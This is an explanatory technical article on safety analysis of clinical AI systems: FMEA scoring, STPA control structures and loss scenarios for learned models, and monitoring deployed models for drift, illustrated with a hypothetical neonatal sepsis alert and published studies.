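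Three physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the work into 30 steps. The physicists then identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes, and agreed on ratings for each cause. Six physicists at four centres in South Africa and Botswana checked that the steps and failures fitted their clinics. Where possible, the team based occurrence ratings on tests with about 500 scans. An algorithm that failed twice was rated 6, which stood for a failure rate below 0.5%. Most of the failures identified never happened in testing, so the team had to estimate how often they would occur.

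They rated each failure mode with and without a set of extra checks. For some tasks, a second algorithm repeated the work by a different method, and the software flagged any disagreement. Other checks compared results with expected values or guided staff through a manual review. With the checks, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68, the highest fell from 504 to 315, and the number of failure modes rated 200 or above fell from 15 to 7.

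The RPNs fell only because the team changed the detection ratings, and it estimated that change without measuring how many errors its checks caught. If it judged a check very effective, for example, it assumed that 20% of the failures that used to go undetected would still go undetected.

Nealon and colleagues later extended the analysis to the assistant's whole workflow and found 290 failure modes, of which 126 were specific to automation. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group involved editing, reviewing and uploading contours, the outlines of tumours and organs that the software draws. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports that both the average and the highest RPN fell after the team changed the interface, the quality checks and the user training. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the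 development of automated planning tools* also describes an FMEA of automated tools in which users' mistakes were the most common errors, ahead of software and equipment errors.

The eleven steps cover the model but not the people who use it, so they omit failures such as a nurse dismissing an alert. To include such failures in its FMEA, a hospital has to add the steps of its own work, from the alert to the first dose of antibiotics.

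Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked four language models to find failures that the earlier analyses of the same software had missed. The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were vague, implausible or irrelevant, which left 79. The three highest-rated failures all concerned responsibility. For example, staff might skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but thought their own procedures would prevent them.

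The language models were worse at rating failure modes than at listing them. Their average severity rating was 7.3, compared with 4.1 from the experts, and their average risk priority number (RPN) was 110, compared with 36. If a hospital used such ratings without checking them, too many failure modes would look urgent.

While these teams made predictions, *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared a prediction with a year of use. The team's hospital in Würzburg had introduced a machine that adapts the treatment plan to a new scan at every session, with AI drawing the contours. Before the first patient was treated, the team had identified 122 failure modes. Over the next year, staff recorded 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments, and most were errors that routine checks caught in time.

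Many of the predicted failures happened or nearly did, but the team had not predicted some of the events. A few unintended clicks could freeze a contour so that it no longer followed the patient's anatomy. In another case, the treatment area just fitted the machine's field in the original plan but was too long for it on the day of treatment. The ranking also changed. Two of the six highest-ranked failures in the new analysis came from steps the hospital had added since the first analysis, and both involved treatments that staff had to enter by hand in a second system. An extra check on the sepsis alert could also introduce new failures, so each new control needs its own row in the FMEA table.

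The second analysis took the team about 100 hours, and Wegener and colleagues estimate that preparing the meetings took about another 100. Many hospital units don't have that time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight, and dropped seven for lack of time.

### Two failures with a score of 90

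Suppose some of the records for the sepsis alert arrive in the wrong file format, and importing them again delays the project by a week. This happens fairly often, and the team gives it a severity of 3, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 5:

3 × 6 × 5 = 90

The wrong alarm threshold has the same score:

9 × 2 × 5 = 90

One of these failures causes a week's delay, while the other doubles the number of late treatments and could kill an infant. Both have RPNs of 100 or less, so the hospital will address neither if it acts only on RPNs above 100.

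Real worksheets contain similar cases. The ratings from Kisling and colleagues below are those with the extra checks in place.

| Failure | Analysis | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff position the patient badly for the scan | Kisling and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| Staff enter the wrong name or ID at the scan | Kisling and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
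| Contours are biased for some ethnic groups | Nair and colleagues | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| The wrong people have permission to approve steps | Nair and colleagues | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |

The risk priority number (RPN) multiplies the severity, occurrence and detection ratings as if they were amounts, but they are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. If each extra point of occurrence means that a cause is twice as common, a cause rated 6 is 16 times as common as one rated 2, but the higher rating only triples the RPN. Three ratings from 1 to 10 also have only 120 different products, so the RPN is coarser than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests.

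The tie is defensible, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can deserve equal effort, and multiplying probability by severity is a normal way to compare them. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. But this works only if severity has a unit, such as infants harmed. They also point out that most AI agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the average needs careful interpretation too.

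A more practical defence is that the RPN only sets the order of discussion, and sensible teams look at every severe failure anyway. Many teams do. Kisling and colleagues, for example, separately listed all 22 entries with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever their RPN. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) compared 62 studies and found several with a similar rule. An influential American guideline, for instance, selects the top 20% of failures by RPN and also every failure with a severity above 8. Such a rule catches severe failures that a badly set RPN threshold would miss, but it is needed only because the RPN can't be trusted to identify them.

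Some teams rank by severity from the start. In a few studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues found, teams did this by writing the three ratings side by side as a single number, with severity first. The wrong threshold becomes 925 and the file format 365, so they no longer tie. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's joint American and German handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a table in which the team looks up its three ratings to find how urgently it should act.

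Ranking by severity first also has drawbacks. A row rated 9, 1, 1 for severity, occurrence and detection always outranks one rated 8, 9, 9, even though the first failure almost never happens and the team would nearly always catch it. On the ward, most rows lead to H1 and have the same severity, so severity hardly helps to order them.

For those rows, the team can estimate late treatments instead. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the wrong threshold reaches the ward and stays for a year, causing six extra late treatments. The expected number is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. If there is a 50% chance that the cleaning script lowers the model's sensitivity from 80% to 78%, adding 0.6 late treatments a year, the expected number is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the script ranks higher. These estimates are also guesses, but they are easy to understand, and the hospital can later compare them with its records.

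The ratings depend on judgement, whichever formula combines them. One study in the review covered three hospitals that offered the same kind of radiotherapy, and counted every failure mode with an RPN of 100 or more as high-risk. It found 22 high-risk failure modes out of 135 at one hospital and 110 out of 146 at another. The second hospital may have been more dangerous, but its staff may just have rated more severely. The cut-offs also vary, from 20 in some studies to 300 in another, partly because the scales differ. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes attempts to predict RPNs with machine learning. That might make the ratings more consistent, but the RPN would still be a product of ratings, with the same flaw.

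### Failures that do harm only together

Analysts normally fill in each row assuming that everything else works. They then rate an infection the model misses as mild because the staff would notice it, and an inattentive nurse as mild because the alert would go off, although the two failures together lead to H1. Always entering the worst credible effect, as in the worksheet above, avoids this underrating but doesn't show how often the two failures coincide.

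A single cause can also defeat two safeguards during development. The row for too few small infants in the training data lists the final test as a control, while an unrepresentative test looks harmless if the training data are good. If the training and test records both come from a hospital that sends its smallest infants elsewhere, both safeguards fail together.

Adding a row for every combination of causes isn't practical, because the 113 causes in Kisling and colleagues' analysis would form 6,328 pairs, even before counting combinations of three. It takes less work to go through the finished worksheet and check whether the cause in each row could also disable that row's controls. This would find the shared hospital and the blood test that both the labels and the doctors' review depend on.

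Another option is a fault tree, which Reliamag recommends using alongside FMEA. The analyst starts from H1 and works down through the events that could cause it, showing which must happen together and which are enough on their own. Several of the radiotherapy studies combined the two methods.

A fault tree consists mostly of failures, but sometimes no failure can be found. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it and does the work incorrectly, even though no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

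## STPA when a learned model is part of the system

Each row of an FMEA starts from a failure, so the technician's mistake does not fit naturally in the table. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that losses can follow even when every component operates properly. STPA also covers these losses, because it looks for decisions that are unsafe in their circumstances.

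The PHA has supplied the losses and hazards, so three steps remain. The team diagrams who controls what, identifies the unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios explaining how those actions could occur.

### Drawing who controls what

The drawing, called a control structure, shows controllers, which can be people, organisations or software, and the processes they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a driver who thinks the car is in Park when it is in Reverse. The driver's next decision may be sensible given that belief and still cause an accident.

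An arrow means only that a controller has a way to send a command or receive information. Later steps examine whether anyone obeys the command and whether the information is right. A first drawing can be coarse, for example showing twelve nurses as a single controller.

For the ward, the control structure looks like this when written as a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
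|---|---|---|---|
| Model team | The alert | Retrain and release the model; set the alarm threshold | Test results; a log of alerts |
| Alert | Which infants nurses examine first | Raise an alert | Monitor readings |
| Nurse | Observation of the infant | Examine the infant; call a doctor | Alerts; the infant's visible signs |
| Doctor | Treatment | Order a blood test; start or stop antibiotics | The nurse's report; alerts; test results |

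Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the control structure sometimes makes flaws obvious before the analysis begins. One such flaw is a controller without the feedback it needs. Here the model team gets a log of alerts, but a missed infection produces no alert, so it isn't logged. The team won't learn about the 20 infants a year whom the alert misses unless someone on the ward reports them.

It is less clear that the alert belongs in the first column, because that depends on whether doctors must use it. The sepsis example comes from a case study in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems under the name PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The case study includes two drawings of the clinical part, both with the same software. If doctors are free to ignore the alert, the doctor is at the top and the alert only supplies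 feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use it, the alert moves above the doctor, and its alarms become control actions.

The hospital's checks should depend on whether a doctor can overrule the alert. If the doctor treats it as one piece of evidence among several, the analysis concentrates on whether the doctor has enough other evidence. The analysis has to treat each false alarm almost as an order if the doctor must respond to every alarm. A ward can drift from the first arrangement to the second without anyone deciding it should, for example if managers start asking why a doctor ignored an alarm.

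Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of both drawings for simplicity. For the ward in this example, a drawing without them would omit much of the human backup, since nurses examine the infants most often and probably catch many of the missed cases that staff notice.

### Finding unsafe control actions

For each control action, the team asks whether a hazard would follow if the action were missing, given in the wrong situation, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Duration matters only for actions that continue over time.

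A complete entry names the controller, the type of problem, the control action, the context and the hazard. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". The context makes this command unsafe, because shifting to Park is safe in a stationary car.

| Control action | Missing | In the wrong situation | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
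|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert raises an alarm | No alarm while an infant has sepsis (H1) | An alarm for an infant without sepsis, on a ward where doctors may treat on the alarm alone (H2) | An alarm when less time remains than staff need to examine and treat the infant (H1) | The alarm stops before a nurse has seen it (H1) |
| The doctor orders antibiotics | No order for an infant who has sepsis (H1) | An order for an infant without sepsis, with no clinical grounds beyond the alert (H2) | An order after the time limit (H1) | The course continues after tests rule out infection (H2), or stops while the infant still has sepsis (H1) |
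| The model team releases a retrained model | No new model after the ward installs monitors on which the old one misses most infections (H1) | A model trained on records that list infected infants as healthy (H1) | Release before the team has tested the model on infants under 1,000 g (H1) | Not applicable, because a release is a single event |

The first entry describes something that happens 20 times a year on the ward, and the staff catch 14 of those. It still counts as unsafe because the definition is based on what would happen in the worst case.

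The PHA does not cover the course of antibiotics that stops too soon. H1 is "an infant with sepsis is not treated in time", but this infant's treatment began in time. The doctors can either define "treated" to include finishing the course or add a third hazard. Nobody noticed this gap while writing the hazards because everyone was thinking about late alerts.

The team can also turn each unsafe control action into a requirement by inverting it. One requirement from the last row is "The model team must test every retrained model on infants under 1,000 g before releasing it." This is more useful to a data scientist than R1, which requires staff to treat every infant in time.

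Rismani and colleagues found that this step needed little change for AI systems, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on technical timing. In their clinical analysis, they identified twelve unsafe control actions, covering the doctor's orders to the laboratory, the doctor's diagnosis and prescription, and the alarm itself. One of the twelve is an alert system raising too many alarms. Each alarm might be reasonable on its own, but together they lead the doctor to ignore later ones.

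### Explaining them with loss scenarios

The final step is to work out why an unsafe control action would happen. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the STPA Handbook has two broad categories of scenario. Either a controller issues an unsafe action, or it issues a sound one that is not received or not carried out properly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) splits each category in two and examines every unsafe control action under all four.

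Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, has turned the four kinds into a stricter procedure, because users told him that this step felt improvised compared with the previous one. Applied to an infant with sepsis who needs antibiotics, they would give:

| Where the problem lies | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| The doctor has correct information but makes an unsafe decision | The alert sounds, but the last nine alarms were false, so the doctor decides to wait |
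| The doctor has wrong or missing information | The model misses the infection, and the nurse's report is reassuring |
| The doctor decides correctly, but the action goes astray | The doctor orders antibiotics, and the order sits unread during a shift change |
| The action arrives, but the process doesn't respond | A nurse gives the antibiotics on time, but the bacteria are resistant |

A team that considers only the model will find the second row and may miss the other three. In the last two rows, the infant's infection goes untreated even though the doctor has not issued an unsafe control action.

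The first row is often the hardest to fill in, because people don't expect a controller to do the wrong thing with the right information. Thomas applies it to the Mars Polar Lander, with a scenario in which the touchdown input correctly shows that the spacecraft is in the air, but the software shuts down the engines anyway. One way to prevent this is a rule that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this rule, which contributed to the crash. The rule looks obvious once someone has written the scenario, but it is much less obvious to an engineer with a thousand pages of design documents.

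To fill in the details, Thomas suggests asking experts why the controller would make such a decision, and insisting on causes that involve no failure as well as those that do. On one real project this took under 15 minutes. For more rigour, the team goes through the parts of the controller one by one, including its responsibilities, decision rule, process model and any conflicting inputs. He reports, without giving figures, that this second procedure often catches unknown flaws but takes longer to teach.

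### Three ways in for a data fault

Data faults enter the analysis as explanations for something a controller does, although none of the three steps mentions training data. They can enter in three main ways.

Training data can introduce flaws into a controller's process model, which is its representation of the system it controls. The alert learns what a healthy infant looks like from its training records. If those records list mildly infected infants as healthy, the alert will stay silent for the next such infant.

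The same labels can also mislead a nurse about how reliable the alert is. Because the test records listed ten infected infants as healthy, the measured sensitivity was 89% instead of 80%. A nurse who hears that the alert catches nine infections in ten will be too reassured when there is no alert, and may put off examining an infant who looks slightly unwell. This effect would not have fitted in the data FMEA's column for effects on the model or its test, because it depends on how a person interprets the test result.

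Across their three case studies, Rismani and colleagues often found that model developers use data that another group collected earlier for its own reasons. Without feedback between the teams, the developers cannot ask what a field means, and the collectors never learn which of their practices caused trouble. The other two cases concerned a learning system that sets insulin doses and software that makes images from text. In an analysis of how a company prepares data for the image software, the team responsible for ethical requirements has too many reviews to do and delivers its requirements late. The product team goes ahead with its old filters, and harmful pictures get into the training set.

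Someone at the hospital that supplied the data knew that it sends its smallest infants elsewhere. The model team did not know this, and the control structure had no arrow between that person and the team.

Unsafe decisions by developers are the third source of hazards. The sepsis case has one control diagram for data collection and processing, with nine unsafe control actions, and another for model development and evaluation, with twelve. These actions include assigning infants to the wrong group ("sepsis" or "control"), choosing unsuitable clinical variables, and tuning the model for overall accuracy when doctors need early detection. In one scenario, developers test the model in a simulation that assumes tidy data and predictable doctors.

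Rismani and colleagues deliberately extended the analysis to development. They drew three boundaries, around data, model development and clinical use, because developers control their data and design choices but not what the model learns from them. A boundary around the model alone would contain very little that anyone could change. Separate boundaries also help to assign responsibility. If a doctor acts wrongly on an alert, the team can ask whether the fault lay in the data, the model's training or the doctor's understanding of the alert, and a different person is responsible in each case.

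The drawback is that a mislabelled training set then counts as a hazard rather than a cause, because it is a state of the smaller system around data processing. Rismani and colleagues marked which of five losses each hazard could lead to: death or injury, lost time, lost credibility, lost privacy and lost quality. They connected a mislabelled or unbalanced training set to death or injury, but not a training set that is too small. Yet too few records of infants under 1,000 g could make a model miss more of them, which leads to H1 just as a wrong label does. This is easy to overlook when the analysis stays inside the data boundary, but a team that starts from H1 and works back to the data would probably consider it.

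The sepsis case is limited evidence. The analysis rests on a published article and conversations with two people who worked on the model. The alert ran in the background and doctors did not see its output, so the clinical part describes how staff might use it. One lead author carried out all three case studies, and the paper does not compare the results with incidents or with another team's analysis. The paper shows that STPA's concepts fit an AI system, which was its main purpose, but it can't show how many of the important scenarios the analysis found.

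### How far into the model should the analysis go?

Before PHASE, few STPA studies covered the development process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 144 papers that mentioned STPA or its underlying theory together with machine learning or robots, and kept the 31 that actually combined the two subjects. Its table marks only 2 of the 31 as modelling development as well as operation. All 31 treated the learned model as a single component, without analysing its internals.

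Their remedy, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure in two directions. One adds the stages of development, from preparing data to deployment. The other opens up the model and draws its layers as separate elements. The example is an automatic emergency brake whose model learned by trial and error in simulation. It yields five unsafe control actions:

| | Unsafe control action, in brief | Where it comes from |
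|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The developer leaves goals out of the reward function | Development |
| UCA-2 | The developer chooses wrong training settings | Development |
| UCA-3 | The braking component does not give the correct signal | Operation |
| UCA-4 | A layer's kernel or stride is too large | Inside the model |
| UCA-5 | The model's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value | Inside the model |

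Ordinary STPA of the brake in use would find UCA-3 but not the first two. A reward function that omits a goal can produce a model that brakes badly, and the developer who could have prevented this does not appear in an analysis of the car on the road. Standard STPA does allow developers to be included, since a controller can be any person or organisation, and PHASE did much the same with the ordinary steps.

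UCA-4 is harder to defend because it treats a fixed property of the model as a control action. A convolutional layer examines an image through a small window called a kernel, which it slides across the image, and the stride is how many pixels the window moves each time. Qi and colleagues reason that a large kernel or stride extracts too little information, so the model may give the wrong signal. That could happen, but an unsafe control action needs a controller that could have acted otherwise, an action, and a context in which the action is unsafe. No controller issues the kernel's size as a command, and the size is the same whether the road is empty or a child is running across it.

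The "unsafe control action" label has some merit. A diagram of layers looks much like a diagram of controllers because data pass from one layer to the next, and listing UCA-4 might prompt an expert to check something that a component-level analysis would skip. However, the analysis no longer identifies who should act, because a layer can't be responsible for anything. It also doesn't define "too large". A large kernel takes in more of the surroundings at once, which may help detect a lorry that fills the frame but make a distant cyclist harder to detect.

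Changing the entry to "The developer selects a kernel and stride that lose pedestrians at the distance from which the car must start braking" fixes both problems. The entry then has a controller, an action and a context, and the context provides a basis for a test. The kernel belongs in the last step, as one possible explanation for UCA-3. UCA-5, which describes an estimation error, also belongs in that step. The remedies proposed for it are mostly standard practice in reinforcement learning. One is to replay past experiences during training, although the design already includes a buffer for this.

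Qi and colleagues rate their own method, DeepSTPA, as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially", though they say DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. They don't report how many of the extra causes mattered or how many hours the analysis took, and no experiment shows that a smaller kernel would have made the brake work better. Most teams would probably do well to stop at the developer's decisions and leave analysis of the layers to whoever investigates a specific failure.

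### Testing what the diagram can't show

Some models turn sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate parts for seeing, planning and steering, so the control structure has one large box in the middle. In *RL-STPA* (April 2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues proposed dividing the mission instead of the model. For a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest, they split the flight into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing), identified unsafe control actions for a phase, and then ran experiments to look for loss scenarios.

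For obstacle avoidance, the unsafe control actions were failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there was none, reacting too late, and not swerving hard enough. The drone then flew past a tree in increasing wind:

| Wind (metres per second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful flights | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90%. The flight paths showed that it mostly failed by swerving too weakly or too hard. The data fault was a gap in the simulated training conditions, which included too little wind. These results give an idea of how often an unsafe action occurs and what makes it more likely, which STPA normally doesn't provide.

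The drone succeeded on 11 of 20 flights (55%) in wind of 9 metres per second. With so few flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, but it is clearly lower than in calm air.

Senczyszyn and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion, that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. But it failed in 5% of flights at that speed. They also define coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did this even in calm air with a single tree. They counted those flights as successes because no crash followed, which confuses the absence of a loss with the absence of a hazard. The first step of STPA is meant to keep losses and hazards separate.

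They also used the findings to change the training, adding stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close. They leave the results to later work, so it is not yet known whether the drone improved. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases and depends on how realistic the simulation is.

A hospital could apply the same idea by replaying data from recorded infections through the alert with some readings removed, delayed or made noisier, to see at which point the alert stops detecting the infections. The results would show which loss scenarios deserve attention first.

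Experiments on a model don't uncover misunderstandings between people and machines. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that supports patients who can't hold the position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't support these patients themselves because of the radiation. The team first wrote down the procedure step by step with clinicians and patient representatives. They then used a method related to HAZOP to find deviations in the technology and the procedure, and STPA to find unsafe actions by the people involved.

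Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or someone misreading what the robot was doing, even though no component had failed. The resulting requirements make the system less dependent on people getting the timing right. For example, the robot may move only after the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved the next step. The robot is a prototype, and so far the analysis has shaped its design but has not prevented any known accident. But the sepsis alert has a similar weakness, because its screen looks normal when the model has no live data.

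Each such safeguard changes the control structure, so Hong and colleagues repeat the analysis after adding a controller, such as an automatic warning for pilots who may misjudge distances. The sepsis alert is also an added controller, and adding it changed what the nurses do.

### Two weaknesses that multiply

A loss scenario can contain more than one weakness. Rismani and colleagues call a harm combinatorial if it comes from a joint effect, such as a gap in the data together with a user's misunderstanding. They give no figures, but the ward's formula can supply some. If the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, late treatments rise from 6 to 12 a year, as the FMEA of the wrong threshold showed. They also rise to 12 if staff notice only 40% of the missed cases instead of 70%. If both happen, the result is:

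100 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.40) = 24

A hospital that analysed the two weaknesses separately and added 6 late treatments for each would expect 18. The real total is 24, because another 6 infants are treated late whom either the old model or the old staff alone would have caught. If one late treatment in 20 is fatal, as guessed earlier, deaths rise from 0.3 to 1.2 a year.

Smaller changes can each pass a check but together put the ward over its limit of 8 late treatments a year. If sensitivity falls only to 75%, the ward has 7.5 late treatments a year. If sensitivity doesn't change but staff notice 60% of the missed cases, it has exactly 8. A reviewer who saw just one of these changes would approve it. Together they cause 100 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 10 late treatments a year.

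The arithmetic shows how bad the combination is, and the loss scenario explains how one reasonable decision could cause both weaknesses. Suppose the nurses complain about false alarms, and the model team responds by raising the alarm threshold. Sensitivity drops to 60%. The remaining alarms are nearly always right, so the nurses start to trust the alert and take its silence as a sign that an infant is well. Over some months, the share of the model's missed cases that they notice drops to 40%.

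During those months, the model team receives only good feedback. There are fewer alarms, a higher share of them are correct, and the complaints have stopped. The log has no entry for any of the 40 infants a year whom the alert now misses, so the doctors have to report every confirmed infection to the model team, including whether the alert sounded and who noticed the illness first. The unsafe control action also leads to a requirement that the team not raise the threshold unless the ward can still meet its limit with less attentive staff.

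## Model drift after release: what to monitor and when to act

In the last scenario, the model team didn't notice that sensitivity had dropped to 60%, because the team tracked alerts and complaints, which were easy to count. If the team had started from H1, it would have counted missed infections.

### From hazards to indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires "safety performance indicators". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the system's safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and someone has to act. For the ward, one claim is that the alert detects enough infections to keep late treatments to 8 a year. That requires a sensitivity of at least 73% if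 staff notice 70% of the missed cases.

Lagging indicators count harm or near misses that have already happened, such as late treatments. Leading indicators, such as monitor readings that stop arriving, can warn of harm before it happens. UL 4600 doesn't allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

A threshold is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. At Stanford Health Care, as Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe, each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person should do. A plan for the ward might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

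| Indicator | Hazard | Act when | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of each infant's latest readings | H1 | Readings are over 15 minutes old | The screen shows that the alert isn't working for this infant; the nurse examines the infant more often |
| Recorded infections replayed through the installed alert every night | H1 | Any result changes unexpectedly | The software engineer restores the previous version |
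| Infected infants detected in time | H1 | 16 or fewer of 25 in three months | The ward doctor orders more frequent examinations; the model team investigates |
| Share of missed infections that staff notice | H1 | Below 60% over a year | The head nurse reviews how staff use the alert |
| Infants given antibiotics on the alert alone | H2 | Any case | The ward doctor reviews the case |
| Late treatments | H1 | More than 8 in a year | The hospital reopens the PHA |

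The 60% comes from the earlier sensitivity calculation. The hospital will have only about 20 missed infections a year from which to estimate that share, so it will be slow to notice a change.

A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators too, with an alarm whenever a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. On the ward, the team would ask after every late treatment which indicator should have changed beforehand, and if none could have, the list of indicators is incomplete.

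### Inputs, outputs and confirmed outcomes

| What the hospital monitors | What this can reveal early | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as readings and missing values | A new type of monitor, a broken connection, smaller infants | A milder strain of bacteria that leaves the readings looking normal |
| Outputs, such as the number of alerts | A model that has stopped running, a badly wrong threshold | A loss of correct alerts among many false ones |
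| Confirmed outcomes | Nothing early, but eventually a fall in sensitivity from any cause | Infections that nobody diagnosed, and anything very recent |

Input monitoring can raise an alarm about a change that hardly matters. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes an example from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model with 48 inputs to predict hospital admissions. Its laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023, and the monitoring system flagged the shift in mid-2023. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the change moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. The effect could have been larger if the model had relied heavily on that test.

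A hospital that checked 48 inputs separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would expect two or three false alarms at every review. Staff would soon stop investigating them. It makes more sense to replay recorded cases with the changed input and see whether any alerts appear or disappear.

At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warns intensive care doctors of organ failure, using blood lactate tests as one of its inputs. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk for these patients was 0.18 when their latest lactate result was under 2 hours old, but only 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient, so the model had apparently learned to treat an old result as a sign of low risk.

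An earlier evaluation on stored data found only a minor effect because it left out times when recent measurements were missing. The model probably had this weakness from the first day, so it is not drift, but drift could make it worse, for instance if a hospital started ordering fewer tests. A monitor that checked only the lactate values might show nothing abnormal, so the ward's plan has a separate row for the age of the readings.

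Counting alerts would not reveal the ward's fall in sensitivity either. Suppose the model gives 100 false alarms and 20 correct alerts in three months. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the correct alerts drop to 15 and the total drops from 120 to 115. Chance alone typically moves such a total by about 11, so a drop of 5 would not stand out.

### Two models that got worse in use

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the scores from 2016 to 2020 with the patients' outcomes. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that the score wrongly flagged 18,288 more patients as a result.

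Most of that fall could have happened without the model becoming worse at telling patients apart. Admissions and deaths fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0% during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the model's error rates had stayed at their 2016 level, this alone would have lowered the share to about 14.9%.

Several ordinary checks would have shown little of the drift. Overall accuracy was stable, and so was the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it. The number of flagged patients couldn't change because the threshold always flags the top tenth. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs didn't remove the drift.

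The study measured a consequence for management but did not measure harm to patients. The health administration uses the flagged group to track the percentage of high-risk patients who receive palliative care. That percentage barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, while the share of these palliative care patients whom the score had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

The last outcomes date from March 2021. The analysis began in January 2023, and the results were published in August 2025, more than four years after those outcomes. The health administration may have noticed the problem sooner.

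Sepsis alerts have drifted before. Kolla and colleagues mention one that produced more alerts early in the pandemic, probably disrupting care. More recent evidence comes from Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, who followed four clinical models for 18 to 24 months after release. One was a sepsis alert for emergency and ward patients:

| | Before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
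| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The slope dropped clearly in the first six months, while the AUROC barely moved. This matters for an alert with a fixed threshold, because a change in the scores changes which patients trigger it even if their ranking stays the same.

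The decline was associated much more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. The inputs most often missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can measure these gaps without waiting for a diagnosis.

Kopanitsa's results come from one organisation and show associations but don't establish causes. He excluded models that had been retrained or given a new threshold, so the sample may overstate how common decline is. The study doesn't cover patient outcomes, and neither the AUROC nor the slope can be converted into a number of missed infections.

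### Outcomes that arrive late or never

For that sepsis alert, the final diagnosis usually reached the records 3 to 14 days after the prediction, compared with two to eight weeks for an outpatient model in the same study. A two-week delay is tolerable on the ward because it adds little to the three months needed to collect enough cases.

Monitoring is harder when the predicted outcome never appears, sometimes because the alert led someone to prevent it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an alert that predicts septic shock. A doctor who sees the alert gives antibiotics, and the patient never goes into shock. The records then look the same as they would after a false alarm, even though the prediction may have been correct and the treatment may have saved the patient's life.

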